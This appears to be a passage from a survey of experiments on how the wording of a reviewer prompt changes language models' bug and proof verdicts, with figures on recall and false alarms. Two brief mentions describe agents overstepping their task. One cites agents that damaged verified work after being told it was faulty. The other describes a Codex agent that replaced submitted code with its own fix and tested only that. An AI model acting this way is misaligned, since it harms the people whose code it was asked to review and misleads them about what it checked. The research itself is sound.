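The warning about a security breach left recall almost unchanged, at 0.23 points below neutral on average. The reminder about false alarms lowered recall by 25.38 points and reduced false alarms by about 25 points. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that models already associate security review with the danger of a breach, so the warning adds little, whereas keeping the development pipeline moving is a new reason to pass the code. If that is right, adding "a miss would be serious" to a security prompt will usually have little effect.

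Results varied by model around these averages. With the breach warning, DeepSeek's recall rose by 8 points and its false-positive rate by 12, while Mistral's false-positive rate fell by 13 points and its recall by only 1. Mistral's change was the largest improvement in separation under any framing instruction, but it brought the model's d′ to only about 0.34.

Telling a model that an earlier scan had marked the code "VULNERABLE" works much like an instruction that presumes a defect. It raised LLaMA 3.3's recall by 17 points and its false-positive rate by 18, but lowered GPT 5.2's recall by 9 points and its false-positive rate by 8. The direction of the effect can depend on the model, but in both cases the two rates moved together.

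### A slope of 0.994

Shahriar and colleagues tested eight models on six opposed pairs of wordings, giving 48 comparisons. For each, they plotted the difference in false-positive rate between the alarming and the reassuring wording against the difference in recall. The fitted line has a slope of 0.994 (95% confidence interval 0.916 to 1.073), and the correlation is 0.965. A wording that raised recall by 10 percentage points typically raised the false-positive rate by about as much. They compare the wording to a volume knob that adjusts how readily a model labels code vulnerable. Only 16 of the 48 comparisons concern framing; the rest concern the code's author or an earlier check.

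They also define a *utility index* to measure whether a wording is worth using:

U = (R₁ − R₀) − (F₁ − F₀)

Here R is recall, F is the false-positive rate, 0 marks the neutral instruction and 1 marks the alternative. They calculate it only for wordings that raise recall above neutral. If both wordings in an opposed pair raise recall, they keep the higher value.

With the violation wording, LLaMA 3.3 flags 68.05% of vulnerable functions, up from 52.18%, and 64.06% of benign ones, up from 49.43%. The index is therefore 15.87 − 14.63 = +1.24. In this test, the wording led the model to flag 69 more vulnerable functions and about 64 more benign ones, a net gain small enough to be due to chance. This is the only positive index among the 16 framing comparisons. Across all 48 comparisons, the index is positive in 14, none from a commercial model, and its highest value is 3.56.

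However, the index is the change in the difference between recall and false-positive rate, not a measure of sensitivity. With equal-width curves, that difference is greatest when the criterion c is 0. GPT 5.2, Claude and Gemini started with c well below 0, at about −1.18, −0.48 and −1.11, so any instruction that only made them more likely to flag code would have a negative index, even if their sensitivity stayed the same. For Gemini, keeping d′ at 0.55 while the false-positive rate rose from 80.0% to 94.2% would give an index of about −7.7. The actual value was −9.28, so most of the apparent harm comes from Gemini's starting point. The index also doesn't capture changes like Mistral's under the breach warning, because recall didn't rise.

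### Which verdicts changed, and for what reasons

Two of the researchers sorted the 14 most common classes of flaw by whether they have a recognizable surface pattern, such as a write past the end of a buffer, or require reasoning about values or program state, such as a division whose divisor can become zero. The difference in recall between "identify violations" and "verify" averaged 23.23 points for the reasoning group and 18.00 for the surface group. The violation wording accounts for much of this, with recall 11.16 points above neutral for the reasoning group and 4.24 for the surface group.

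The surface flaws left less room for improvement than the flaws that need reasoning. Under the neutral instruction, four of the models already caught an average of 91% of the surface flaws, against 79% of the reasoning flaws. The larger gain on the reasoning flaws could also mean that an adversarial goal makes models think harder about difficult cases. Shahriar and colleagues think these cases lie closer to the models' decision boundary, where a small push is enough to change the verdict. The comparison covers only recall, so it can't distinguish harder thinking from such a push.

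The reasons models gave for their new verdicts are more direct evidence, though there are few of them. GPT 5.2 passed nine vulnerable functions under the neutral instruction but flagged them when the prompt attributed the code to a principal security engineer. It named the real flaw in two cases, was partly right in another two, and was clearly wrong in the other five. In one of those five, the function crashed if its input contained duplicate names, but GPT 5.2 reported a dangling pointer that did not exist. All nine would count as detections in the recall figures.

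These nine cases come from the author-reputation test, and from a model that became more suspicious, not less, when the author was distinguished. We can't use them to estimate how often a violation instruction produces detections for the wrong reason.

### Reviewers that barely discriminated

These reviewers could hardly tell vulnerable functions from benign ones under any instruction, which is a serious objection to reading the slope as a general law about suspicious instructions. Half of the test functions were vulnerable, so flagging functions at random would give a precision of about 0.50. The models' precision stayed between 0.49 and 0.55 in the author and earlier-check conditions. With framing, it ranged from 0.45 to 0.61, and the highest value came from LLaMA 3.3 when it flagged only 11% of the vulnerable functions and 7% of the benign ones.

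If d′ is 0, recall equals the false-positive rate at every threshold, so any change in readiness to flag must move both by the same amount. But the two move by different amounts for the reviewer in the 200-function example, whose d′ is 1.37. Lowering a strict threshold can raise recall by 20 points and the false-positive rate by 11, while lowering an already low threshold can raise recall by 10 points and the false-positive rate by 24. The slope of 0.994 is therefore to be expected from reviewers near chance, but there is no reason to expect it from better ones.

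The same pattern appears when the instructions stay the same and only the voting rule changes. *MultiVer* (Rajan, 2026) combined the verdicts of four agents, each checking a different aspect of Python code. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5 with a reasoning budget of 10,000 tokens. With a weighted vote, the system flagged 37.7% of vulnerable functions and 35.3% of fixed ones. When a warning from either the security or the correctness agent was enough, it flagged 82.7% and 85.0%. The change raised recall by 45 percentage points and the false-positive rate by almost 50, without making the system any better at telling vulnerable functions from fixed ones.

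A "bug present" prompt can't have much effect on a reviewer that already flags nearly everything. In *When AI Agrees Too Much*, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) found that five of six models flagged at least 88% of patched files under a neutral prompt. Suggesting or asserting a vulnerability changed those rates by at most about five percentage points.

The objection limits what the main experiment can prove, but the experiment is still informative. If the violation wording had led the models to read the code properly, recall would have risen well above the false-positive rate, and it didn't. The experiment doesn't show how the same wording affects a reviewer that can already find vulnerabilities.

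The test's format left the models almost no room to work anything out before deciding, which is the only way an instruction to look for violations can improve their judgment. They had to answer without writing any text beforehand, give the verdict before the explanation, and keep the explanation to ten words or fewer. The task was also hard, since the two versions of a function often differ by a single check. Some functions can't be judged alone, because whether they are vulnerable depends on the code that calls them.

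### More room to reason

Later tests suggest that the ten-word limit is only part of the problem. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, tested 68 models on pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions, allowing most models up to 32,768 tokens of output. Their net score is the share of pairs a model gets right minus the share it gets backwards. Recall is the share it gets right plus the share where it flags both versions, and the false-positive rate is the share it gets backwards plus that same both-flagged share. The net score therefore equals recall minus the false-positive rate, and the utility index measures the change in that difference.

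No model scored above 0.22, and the 95% interval included zero for 37 of the 68. The reviewer with a d′ of 1.37 would score 0.50 at its neutral setting. Grok 4.3, one of the best, got 25.4% of pairs right and 3.7% backwards, but flagged both versions in 53.0%. Almost all the models gave both versions the same answer more often than they would have if the two verdicts were independent. This suggests they were reacting to the text the two versions share, such as a risky operation, and overlooking the check that made one of them safe. The prompt asked for the verdict on the first line, so models without a separate reasoning phase had to decide before explaining. Cichoń and Dmitruk used only one prompt, so their results don't show whether a different instruction would help.

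In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) told their models to reason step by step before giving a verdict. They tested 187 PrimeVul pairs, choosing short functions and kinds of flaw that a reader can often detect from the function alone. With its separate reasoning mode off, a DeepSeek model flagged 45% of the vulnerable functions and about 27% of the patched ones. With the mode on, it flagged 78% and 64%. d′ was roughly 0.49 with the mode off and 0.41 with it on, so the extra reasoning made the model flag more functions of both kinds without visibly improving its ability to tell them apart. Both values are higher than DeepSeek V3.1's 0.14 in the main experiment, but the model and the functions also differ, so the step-by-step instruction may not be the cause.

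Some function-level results are better. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports false-positive rates of 15% to 46% for leading general models on a different set of functions.

*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* argues for a specialized model, which is a reason for some caution, but its figures suggest that models can do clearly better than chance even on isolated functions.

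### A specific accusation

Liu and Gao's main experiment suggests that it matters what the reviewer is told to be suspicious of. They added notes in the style of a static analyzer, a program that inspects code without running it. Some notes on patched functions falsely claimed that a particular check was missing. Although a suspicious instruction causes false alarms, these false notes led to fewer of them than true notes about the same operations did, because the models looked for the check and found it. The DeepSeek model correctly passed 79% of patched functions with the false notes, compared with 67% with the true ones. With reasoning mode on, it passed 55%, compared with 37%.

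False reassurances were more harmful than false alarms. When the notes on vulnerable functions claimed that the missing check was there, the DeepSeek model's recall fell from 75% to 64%. Across seven other models, false reassurances again moved verdicts toward their claim more than false alarms did. Liu and Gao point out that if the notes had only changed how willing the models were to flag code, verdicts would have moved by similar amounts in both directions.

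Unlike "VULNERABLE" or "identify potential violations", a claim that a certain line lacks a bounds check gives the reviewer something to look up, which fits the case for naming a checkable error instead of only calling for suspicion. *Beyond True or False* (2026) also found that naming the class of vulnerability generally improved models' reasoning, especially for stronger models, although fewer than 30% of responses reasoned correctly about both versions of the same code.

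The comparison is limited because Liu and Gao put their claims in a tool's notes, not in the reviewer's instructions, and made every false claim refutable from the function itself. A vaguer request for a second look did worse in their small preliminary test. When they asked the model to revisit its verdicts on 30 pairs in light of the analyzer's concerns, it changed seven verdicts, and five of those changes raised false alarms on functions it had correctly passed.

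### Reviewers with tools and a whole repository

Current security reviewers often work as agents that can open other files and trace how a function is used. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, tested eight models this way on 265 real code changes from projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. Each change had introduced a vulnerability that the project later fixed. The agent was given the change and the repository but no hint of the flaw, and a model judge gave credit only if the agent explained the actual cause.

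Recall ranged from 32.5% for MiniMax M3 to 78.1% for Grok 4.6, with GPT-6 sol at 76.2%. In 68% of the misses, the agent reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw, but the judge rejected its explanation. A test that accepted any flag on the right file would have counted those reports as detections, just as verdict-only recall counts GPT 5.2's report of a dangling pointer that did not exist.

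These agents also seem to respond to a fix, which the function-level reviewers mostly did not. Yang and colleagues had them review a repaired version of each change. When an agent's only finding on the original had been correct, it reported nothing on the repaired version almost half the time, compared with about one time in six when that finding had been wrong. This suggests some ability to tell repaired code from flawed code, but it doesn't give a false-positive rate, because the repaired code may contain other flaws and Yang and colleagues did not check whether each remaining finding was true.

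Models with access to a repository can also raise false alarms. *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (2026) gave 27 models read-only terminal access and the class of a known vulnerability. Models that were good at locating the vulnerable files could still report unsupported locations after the vulnerability was fixed.

Yang and colleagues also compared ordinary coding agents with two security-focused setups, keeping the underlying model the same. OpenAI's Codex Security lowered recall by 8.3 points, mostly because it more often returned no findings. Anthropic's Defending Code raised recall by 7.7 points on the tasks it completed, with more findings and at about ten times the median cost. It found six vulnerabilities that none of the eight ordinary agents had found, but each report that included one of them contained more than a dozen findings. The setups differ in much more than tone, so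 this comparison can't isolate the effect of an adversarial instruction. None of these later studies gave a capable agent matched neutral and adversarial instructions and measured both kinds of error.

Whether a dozen extra findings are worth having depends on how easily someone can check them. For memory errors, a program can do much of the checking. *Revelio* (2026), an agent that searches repositories for such errors, had no false positives in a test that counted a report as false unless its triggering input reproduced the flaw. It also found more of the known vulnerabilities than the general coding agents it was compared with. An agent held to that standard can search as aggressively as possible, because no suspected flaw is confirmed without a working input. However, it can confirm only flaws that such an input can expose.

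## Reviewing code for ordinary bugs and for conformance to a specification

Ordinary bugs are a better test of how a reviewer's instructions are worded than security flaws are, because the reviewers in Shahriar and colleagues' experiment could barely detect security flaws. When a short function comes with a written requirement, current models catch nearly every planted bug and accept most correct versions.

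### Asking for an explanation and a fix

Jin and Chen gave five models a requirement and a Python function, using one of three prompts. The shortest prompt required only a yes-or-no verdict on whether the code met the requirement. The second also required a brief explanation. The fullest required the verdict and, if it was no, the lines or conditions at fault and a corrected program.

On the 164 tasks of HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, GPT-4o wrongly flagged 26.2% of the correct programs under the shortest prompt, 58.5% when it also had to explain, and 73.2% when it had to supply a fix as well. It missed 2.4% of the buggy programs under the shortest prompt and none under the other two. Across all five models and three collections, the average false-positive rate rose from 41.9% under the shortest prompt to 60.7% under the fullest, while recall rose from 88.5% to 92.1%.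 Calculated from those averages, d′ falls from about 1.4 to 1.1 and c from about −0.5 to −0.8. Averages over such different models are only a rough guide, but they suggest that the fullest prompt lowered the threshold for flagging code without making the models better at telling buggy programs from correct ones.

None of these prompts instructs the model to doubt the program, presume a bug or act as a critic, and the longer ones only add tasks. They are therefore only indirect evidence about adversarial framing. They measure a likely confound, because instructions to attack code usually come with instructions to explain or repair what is wrong.

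It's unclear why asking for more output would change the verdict. The fullest prompt asks for the yes or no first, so a model that doesn't reason privately beforehand can't use its explanation to decide. The request may suggest a "no", since it describes only what to do after that answer. This fits GPT-4o's results, where 93% of the 61 cases in which the explanation contradicted the verdict were rejections of code that the explanation described as fine. But Gemini 2.0 Flash mostly made the opposite mistake, accepting code and then listing defects in it.

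Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 explanations that models gave for rejecting code the study counted as correct. In nearly half, the model claimed that the algorithm was faulty, often without giving an input that would prove it. In another 14%, the model added a requirement that the task did not contain. Jin and Chen concluded that models mostly invent plausible failures, but this conclusion depends on the programs being correct, and many of them were incorrect.

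### Correct programs that were not correct

Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the study in November 2026 using the original programs and prompts with six newer models from six vendors. Farrag first ran the programs against the strongest public tests and found serious problems with the labels.

The worst flaws were in MBPP, a collection of basic Python problems that supplied most of the pairs. Its released test code defined assertions but never called them, so every function that loaded passed, including 252 buggy ones. The 533 pairs covered only 91 distinct requirements, so each "correct" program counted about six times. Eight of those programs failed stronger tests, and they appeared in 46 pairs. In HumanEval, 17 supposedly correct programs also failed. Other programs were wrongly labeled buggy. More than half of the distinct buggy MBPP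 programs did not compile, mostly because of indentation, which the prompts told reviewers to ignore. Apart from their indentation, 28 of these "buggy" programs were identical to correct ones.

Farrag dropped the doubtful programs, added Java translations of the HumanEval tasks, and kept 424 correct and 612 buggy programs. On this audited set, the false-positive rate was 10.6% when the prompt asked for a verdict alone, 14.0% when it also asked for an explanation, and 16.0% when it asked for a fix as well. When the same model reviewed the same program, asking for all three raised the false-positive rate by 5.4 percentage points over asking for a verdict alone (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 6.7). Recall rose only from 99.0% to 99.2%. The false-positive rate increased for all six models, from 2.6 points for GPT-6 Luna to 8.3 for Qwen 3.8 Flash.

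Even the audited labels marked some defective programs as correct. Farrag examined all 135 programs that were labelled correct but that at least one model had rejected under the fullest prompt, and 77 of them had a real defect. In one MBPP task, the function must return the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For an input of 7, the reference program returns 6, but 6! is 720, which is not divisible by 7. Many of the Java translations mishandled integer overflow or negative remainders. Of the other rejected programs, 29 had ambiguous requirements, and Farrag found no defect in 23.

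The table gives false-positive rates at each stage.

| Models and labels | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% | 18.8 |
| Farrag's models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% | 5.4 |
| Farrag's models, audited labels | 10.6% | 16.0% | 5.4 |
| Farrag's models, after the check of rejected programs | 3.7% | 5.9% | 2.2 |

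Better labels can't explain the biggest fall, from 60.7% to 20.3%, because it happened with the original labels. The models, their settings and the date all changed at once. The prompt's proportional effect stayed about the same. The fullest prompt multiplied false alarms by 1.45 in the original study and by 1.37 to 1.6 in the replication, depending on the labels.

The last two rows also show that many of the extra rejections were correct. On the audited labels, the fullest prompt produced a net 136 more rejections of "correct" programs across 2,537 comparisons. After Farrag removed the defective programs, the increase was about 46 in 2,082. Roughly 90 of the extra rejections, about two thirds, were therefore of defective programs. That figure drops to about 50 if programs that fail only at a numeric limit, such as the largest integer a type can hold, count as correct. The 99% recall doesn't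 include these detections because it covers only the deliberately buggy programs. The longer prompt may therefore have raised recall for subtle defects that nobody had planted, while raising the false-alarm rate by 2 to 4 points. A lower threshold for rejection would have the same two effects, so these results don't prove that the prompt improved the model's judgment.

The true false-positive rates in the final row could be slightly higher than reported. Farrag searched for defects mainly in rejected programs, so some defective programs that every model accepted probably still count as sound.

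The longer prompt had less effect on stronger models. The increase on the audited set was 1.9 points for Claude Opus 5.5, against 7.8 for Claude Haiku 5.5, and 2.1 points for Qwen 3.7 Plus, against 8.3 for the smaller Qwen model. Two pairs of models don't establish a rule, but Laddha and colleagues' persona test showed a similar pattern, with little effect on the strongest judges.

### What the extra work is worth

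A developer can check a rejection that comes with an explanation and a fix. In one case, Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected a function for the greatest common divisor and showed that gcd(35, 21) leads to gcd(14, 21), which then calls itself with the same arguments forever. It proposed moving the remainder to the second argument, and the repaired function passed its tests. Among correct rejections of buggy programs, 93.1% of the proposed fixes passed the task's tests, or 85.1% on the two strongest test suites. Model judges found that 99.5% of the explanations identified the planted defect.

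Fixes to correct code are riskier. Of 121 fixes to programs that still counted as correct after the second check, 28.9% broke the program or did not run. Farrag also cites an experiment by Mao and colleagues in which agents damaged verified work after being told it was faulty. If a reviewer is also allowed to edit the code, presuming a defect can therefore lead it to damage working code as well as raise a false alarm.

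Jin and Chen proposed using the fix to test the objection. Their filter runs the original program and the fixed one on the same inputs, and drops the objection if the two behave identically or if the fix fails where the original passes. On HumanEval, this cut the average false-positive rate from 54.8% to 16.3%. In Farrag's replication, the filter removed only 62 of 195 rejections of correct-labelled Python programs, and recall fell from 99.2% to 98.8%. The gain was smaller partly because some of the rejections were justified. In 64 of the remaining cases, the fix and the "correct" program gave different outputs for an allowed input. The requirement supported the fix in 57 of these and the program in 2.

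Permission to run code did not by itself make the objections more reliable. Farrag gave the fullest prompt to OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-6.2 Astra, for 300 of the HumanEval programs. It caught every buggy program but also flagged 18.2% of the correct ones, about twice the average for the six models without tools. The agent ran commands in 171 reviews, and in 168 of those it replaced the submitted program with its own fix and tested only the fix, which doesn't prove that the original was broken. An instruction to make the submitted program fail would have directed the agent to test that program.

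### Hardware reviewers that reject correct code unprompted

High false-positive rates also occur when the prompt neither sounds hostile nor demands a fix. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on 114 pairs of correct and buggy modules in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Most of the buggy modules were real failures of code-writing models, and simulation confirmed which modules were correct and which were buggy. The reviewer saw one module with its specification and judged whether they were consistent. The prompt contained one mild caution against assuming that syntactically valid code works.

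Eleven of the 12 models missed at most 3.5% of the buggy modules, but the share of correct modules they rejected ranged from 2% to 59%. Together, the 12 models produced 325 false alarms and 59 misses. The table shows results for five of the reviewers.

| Reviewer | Recall | False-positive rate | Detections that named the real defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 96.5% | 1.8% | 110 of 110 |
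| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 13.2% | 111 of 114 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.5% | 28.9% | 105 of 110 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 58.8% | 103 of 112 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.7% | 41.2% | 47 of 84 |

Recall is already so high that an adversarial instruction could help most of these models find few additional defects, and for GPT-4.1 it would target the wrong kind of error. Some models misapplied the language's rules about bit widths, and others invented requirements about timing or reset style. As in Farrag's audit, the reviewers were sometimes right to reject code labelled "correct". All 12 rejected one such module whose reference did not match its own specification.

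Mahmud compared real and artificial bugs in the same 42 designs. The models missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 bugs made by changing a single operator. A test of recall that uses only single-operator bugs can therefore leave a stricter instruction almost no room for improvement, even if the instruction would help with real bugs.

### Did the reviewer find the actual bug?

The last column of the table comes from an audit of all 1,309 correct detections. Two models from different companies read each explanation alongside the correct module and the simulation output, without knowing which reviewer wrote the explanation. A third model settled disagreements, and a person checked the explanations labelled spurious. In 94% of the detections, the reviewer named the real defect. Of the others, 50 relied on a false technical claim, and most of the remainder were too vague to credit. GPT-4.1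 and GPT-5.4, for instance, both flagged a module with a faulty reset but blamed a construct that the language allows.

The 94% is a share of detections only. With the 325 flags on correct modules included, 1,234 of the 1,634 flags, or about 76%, named a real defect.

Although GPT-4.1 rejects 59% of correct modules, it named the real defect in 92% of its detections. It can usually find a defect when there is one, but it also often reports one when there isn't, and a "there is a bug, find it" instruction would encourage that failure. Llama 3.3 70B was often right by accident, since its recall drops from 74% to 41% when only detections with the right reason are counted.

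The audit is also uncertain. Its two judges agreed on 93% of the explanations, but each favored those by its own company's models, by up to 9 points. The human check confirmed 48 of the 50 spurious labels.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Mahmud also found that rewording the prompt reduced false alarms. The default prompt asked for the verdict before the reason. The alternative asked for the reason first and told the model to trace the signals, operators and timing before deciding. Three models that normally gave short answers benefited most. In the table, d′ is calculated from the reported rates.

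| Model | Verdict first: recall / false positives | d′ | Reason first: recall / false positives | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% / 58.8% | 1.89 | 91.2% / 19.3% | 2.22 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 97.4% / 53.5% | 1.85 | 86.0% / 18.4% | 1.98 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.5% / 38.6% | 2.10 | 96.5% / 15.8% | 2.81 |

Gemma became better at telling correct modules from buggy ones, with far fewer false alarms and no loss of recall. The two GPT-4.1 models mostly just applied a higher threshold for flagging a module. Their accuracy still rose by 12 to 16 points, because they had been flagging far too readily for a test in which only half the modules were buggy.

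Mahmud then tested the order of reason and verdict separately from the instruction to trace. Putting the reason first, without the instruction, raised accuracy by about 8 points on average. Adding the instruction but leaving the verdict first tripled the length of the output and lowered accuracy by about a point. Making both changes raised accuracy by about 13 points. Asking these models for careful work is therefore of little use if they give the verdict first. In 15 responses to the default prompt, a model gave a verdict and then reasoned to the opposite one.

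Jin and Chen's fullest prompt has the same flaw, since it asks for analysis after the yes-or-no answer. If an adversarial prompt asks for reasoning first and the neutral prompt it is compared with doesn't, an improvement could be credited to the harsh wording when the order caused it. This matters less for models that already reasoned at length before answering, because their results changed little.

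### Cautious, harsh and philosophical reviewers

Direct tests of critical personas on code are fewer and weaker. In August 2026, the blogger clementzach had two inexpensive models write solutions to about 400 basic Python problems. Each model then reviewed its own solutions and the other's, once as a cautious, thorough coder and once as a creative problem-solver with less regard for convention.

In 535 reviews of buggy solutions, the creative persona had about 19% higher odds of catching the bug than the cautious one, or roughly four percentage points at a recall near 30%. Having a different model review the code had about twice the effect. The persona made no visible difference to the share of programs that were still wrong after the reviewer tried to fix them. Neither persona was hostile, there was no neutral control, and the post reports no false-positive rates. The overall recall it reports,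 12.1%, is also inconsistent with its own regression. The results show at most that asking for caution did not help the models find more bugs.

The harsh-critic prompt is closer to a hostile instruction. Zivtech's *harsh-critic Performance* (2026) reports an overall quality score of 15.1% for the baseline critic, 22.1% for the first version and 58.6% for the second, labelled "Even Harsher". The model changed along with the prompt, from Claude Sonnet for the first version to the larger Claude Opus for the second, so the results don't show how much of the 36.5-point increase came from the prompt. The page also doesn't state the baseline's model or the number of items.

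The second version also had a "false positive rate" of 78.7%, which Zivtech defines as how often the reviewer flags items that are not genuine issues. This seems to mean the share of findings that were wrong, rather than the share of sound items that were flagged. If so, about four in five findings were wrong. Zivtech calls the tradeoff acceptable given the higher detection rate. Its overall score combines detection, coverage, breadth of perspective and quality of evidence, but does not list false positives as a component, so a reviewer could raise its score by reporting more findings, genuine or not.

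According to Zivtech's *harsh-critic finds what's wrong and what's missing*, the prompt sets out a detailed review procedure as well as a tone. The reviewer predicts likely problem areas before reading closely, traces how the code runs, and looks at it as a security engineer, a newcomer and an operations engineer. It then lists what is missing and audits its own findings. Zivtech credits the search for omissions with 33 items, against none without it, but doesn't report how many were real. The benchmark is evidence that a long, demanding critic prompt on a strong model can produce many findings, most of them apparently false, but it doesn't isolate the effect of harshness.

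Bansal (2026), in *Philosophical Dispositions as Behavioral Constraints for AI-Assisted Code Review*, reports the opposite result on false alarms. Claude Opus reviewed 50 pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) through four "lenses", including a Cynic that looks for what can be removed and a Skeptic that looks for unverified claims. It produced 601 findings, and Bansal judged none of them false.

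That count of zero false positives is weak evidence. Bansal designed the system and was the only judge, and acknowledges the lack of a second one. A finding counted as false only if it was factually wrong, so debatable or pointless findings did not count. Bansal did not assess false positives in the control condition. The prompt also required two to five findings from each lens, so the reviewer could not report that a clean change had no problems.

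The control was a plain request to the same model to review the change thoroughly and list all issues. It covered 34 of the 50 pull requests. About half of the findings from the lenses did not appear in the control's reviews. This suggests the lenses direct attention to different things, but a second run of the plain prompt would probably also have turned up new findings. *SWR-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of review comments, found that single passes vary considerably and miss different defects from run to run. The lenses found 46% of the issues that human reviewers had raised.

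### Real pull requests

No published experiment appears to have compared hostile and neutral wording on real pull requests while keeping everything else the same. The closest is *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), which tested two agents on 174 pull requests that had each introduced a bug the project later fixed. One agent reviewed each change in a single pass, and the other made a first pass and then repeatedly looked for bugs it had missed, while also revising its existing comments. A model judge classified every comment as a hit on the known bug, a valid suggestion, or noise, which includes trivial and irrelevant remarks as well as false ones. The counts below are calculated from the paper's reported rates.

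| Model and agent | Known bugs found, of 174 | Noise comments per pull request | Share of comments that were useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, single pass | 47 | 1.2 | 84% |
| GPT-5.2, told to find missed bugs | 57 | 2.2 | 66% |
| GPT-5 mini, single pass | 32 | 1.3 | 74% |
| GPT-5 mini, told to find missed bugs | 48 | 4.5 | 48% |

GPT-5.2 made about 16 additional noise comments for each additional known bug it found, and GPT-5 mini made about 35. Pereira and colleagues suggest that the smaller model struggles to disagree when the prompt implies there is more to find, and so produces noise instead. An instruction that presumes a defect would be expected to have this effect, but the agent also had more passes over the code, so the instruction may not be responsible for either the additional bugs found or the additional noise. Every pull request contained a known bug, so the test can't measure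 how often the agents would leave a clean change alone.

The amount of measured noise also depends on the judge's instructions. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) includes a strict judge, which counts speculation without evidence as noise, and a lenient one, which is told to be generous to comments that are related or clearly useful. Comparing two framings requires using the same judge for both, preferably one that isn't shown which instruction produced each comment.

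The reviewer's prompt in *Adversarial Review* (2026) would make a suitable neutral control because it instructs the model to look for bugs, logic errors and missing edge cases, and to say so if the change looks correct. The adversarial part of that system is a second agent that challenges the review. Neither neutral nor adversarial wording gives the reviewer knowledge it lacks, and *SWR-Bench* attributes most false positives on pull requests to missing context and unfamiliar project conventions.

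## Reviewing mathematical proofs

The usual proof that √2 is irrational contains the step "a² is even, so a is even." Textbooks seldom justify it, because readers know that odd numbers have odd squares. The step "a² is divisible by 12, so a is divisible by 12" has the same form but is false, since 36 is divisible by 12 and 6 is not. A reviewer that demands a justification for every claim will object to both steps, while one that looks for a small counterexample to each claim will object only to the second.

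A proof fails if its conclusion depends on even one false step, whereas a program with a bug may still work for most inputs. This is a reason to want a harsh reviewer. But every readable proof skips steps, and whether a skipped step is acceptable depends on the intended reader. A stricter instruction can therefore change what the reviewer counts as a defect, as well as how readily it reports one.

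Collections of graded proofs differ in how they classify flaws. In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), experts separated fatal errors, which invalidate the argument, from recoverable ones such as notation slips. They read each proof to the end because the first error is not always the fatal one. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) labeled written proofs with the help of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Its labels count the first unjustified step as an error even if the step is true.

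The convention for when a missing justification counts as an error can change which reviewer scores higher. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained two small models of the same size, one on their own labels and one on human labels. The first did better on four of five test sets but scored 8.1 points lower on ProcessBench, where a missing justification counts only if it affects the solution's validity. They think the difference in convention explains most of that gap, though they haven't tested this directly.

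### A strict prompt and its cost

Naik and colleagues tested two commercial models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and four smaller open models as proof reviewers. Language models had written the proofs for problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and human experts had already graded them. In two of the three collections, only a score of 7 out of 7 counted as correct, so a reviewer that accepted a proof with a one-point mistake had missed an error. The reviewers had no reference solution.

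One prompt gave minimal instructions, another set out a scoring scheme, and a third, called GIMO, required a strict step-by-step check. GIMO brought missed errors close to zero for most models by making them reject many correct proofs. It lowered the balanced accuracy of GPT-5.2, at high reasoning effort, by 27.3 points. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of correct proofs accepted, so unless recall also fell, the false-positive rate rose by at least 54.6 points. Naik and colleagues suggest that a model checking one step at a time can miss the wider structure of a proof, which may resolve what looks like a local inconsistency.

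The smaller models had a different weakness. On average, they missed flawed proofs at a rate 13.3 percentage points higher than the commercial models, while their false-positive rate differed by only 1.1 points. Sometimes a model repeated the flawed reasoning and accepted it, and sometimes it filled in a missing argument itself and then accepted the proof as complete. It isn't clear that a harsher tone in the instructions would prevent either error.

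### Twelve prompts for 140 flawed proofs

Naik and colleagues next checked whether the smaller models could identify the actual errors. GPT-5 Mini, given the correct proof and the grading rubric, described the error in each of 140 flawed proofs, and the researchers inspected 15 of those descriptions. Claude Code, a programming agent, then repeatedly revised a set of prompts, aiming for at least one of them to lead the open model GPT-OSS-120B to the right error in each flawed proof.

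The strictest prompt in the final set of twelve is "Extreme Skeptic". Its default verdict is "incorrect", every claim must be justified "however obvious it seems", and any doubt about any step is enough to reject the proof. With this prompt, GPT-OSS-120B identified the right error in 108 of the 140 proofs. With all twelve prompts combined, it did so in 137, including 29 of the 32 it had missed with Extreme Skeptic.

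The other prompts mostly direct the model's search for errors. "False Lemma Verifier" has the model try to disprove each stated lemma with a simple counterexample. "Proof Repair" has it look for changes that would make the proof correct, and count the proof as wrong if it needs any. This uses the model's tendency to silently fix proofs to find errors instead. The prompts led to quite different verdicts, with False Lemma Verifier and another prompt, "Strict Grader", disagreeing on 51% of the problems.

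These prompts also rejected correct proofs. On the full collection of 1,000 proofs, the worst prompt rejected 37.3% of the correct ones. Extreme Skeptic, like other stricter prompts, missed few flawed proofs but had a higher false-positive rate. False Lemma Verifier had a very low false-positive rate but missed many errors, as expected of a prompt that requires a counterexample. The minimal prompt missed the most errors.

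The figure of 137 shows what the model can find and shouldn't be read as the recall of a usable reviewer. Each flawed proof had twelve chances to draw a correct objection, and a correct proof reviewed the same way would have twelve chances to draw a spurious one. The search also tuned the prompts on the same 140 proofs. Naik and colleagues asked for general prompts, but the False Lemma Verifier prompt contains a specific warning about lemmas on splitting trees by removing an edge, which suggests some tailoring. With the same twelve prompts, Qwen3.5-35B flagged only 90 of the 140 proofs, and about 85% of those flags matched the described error.

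### Eight acceptances out of twelve

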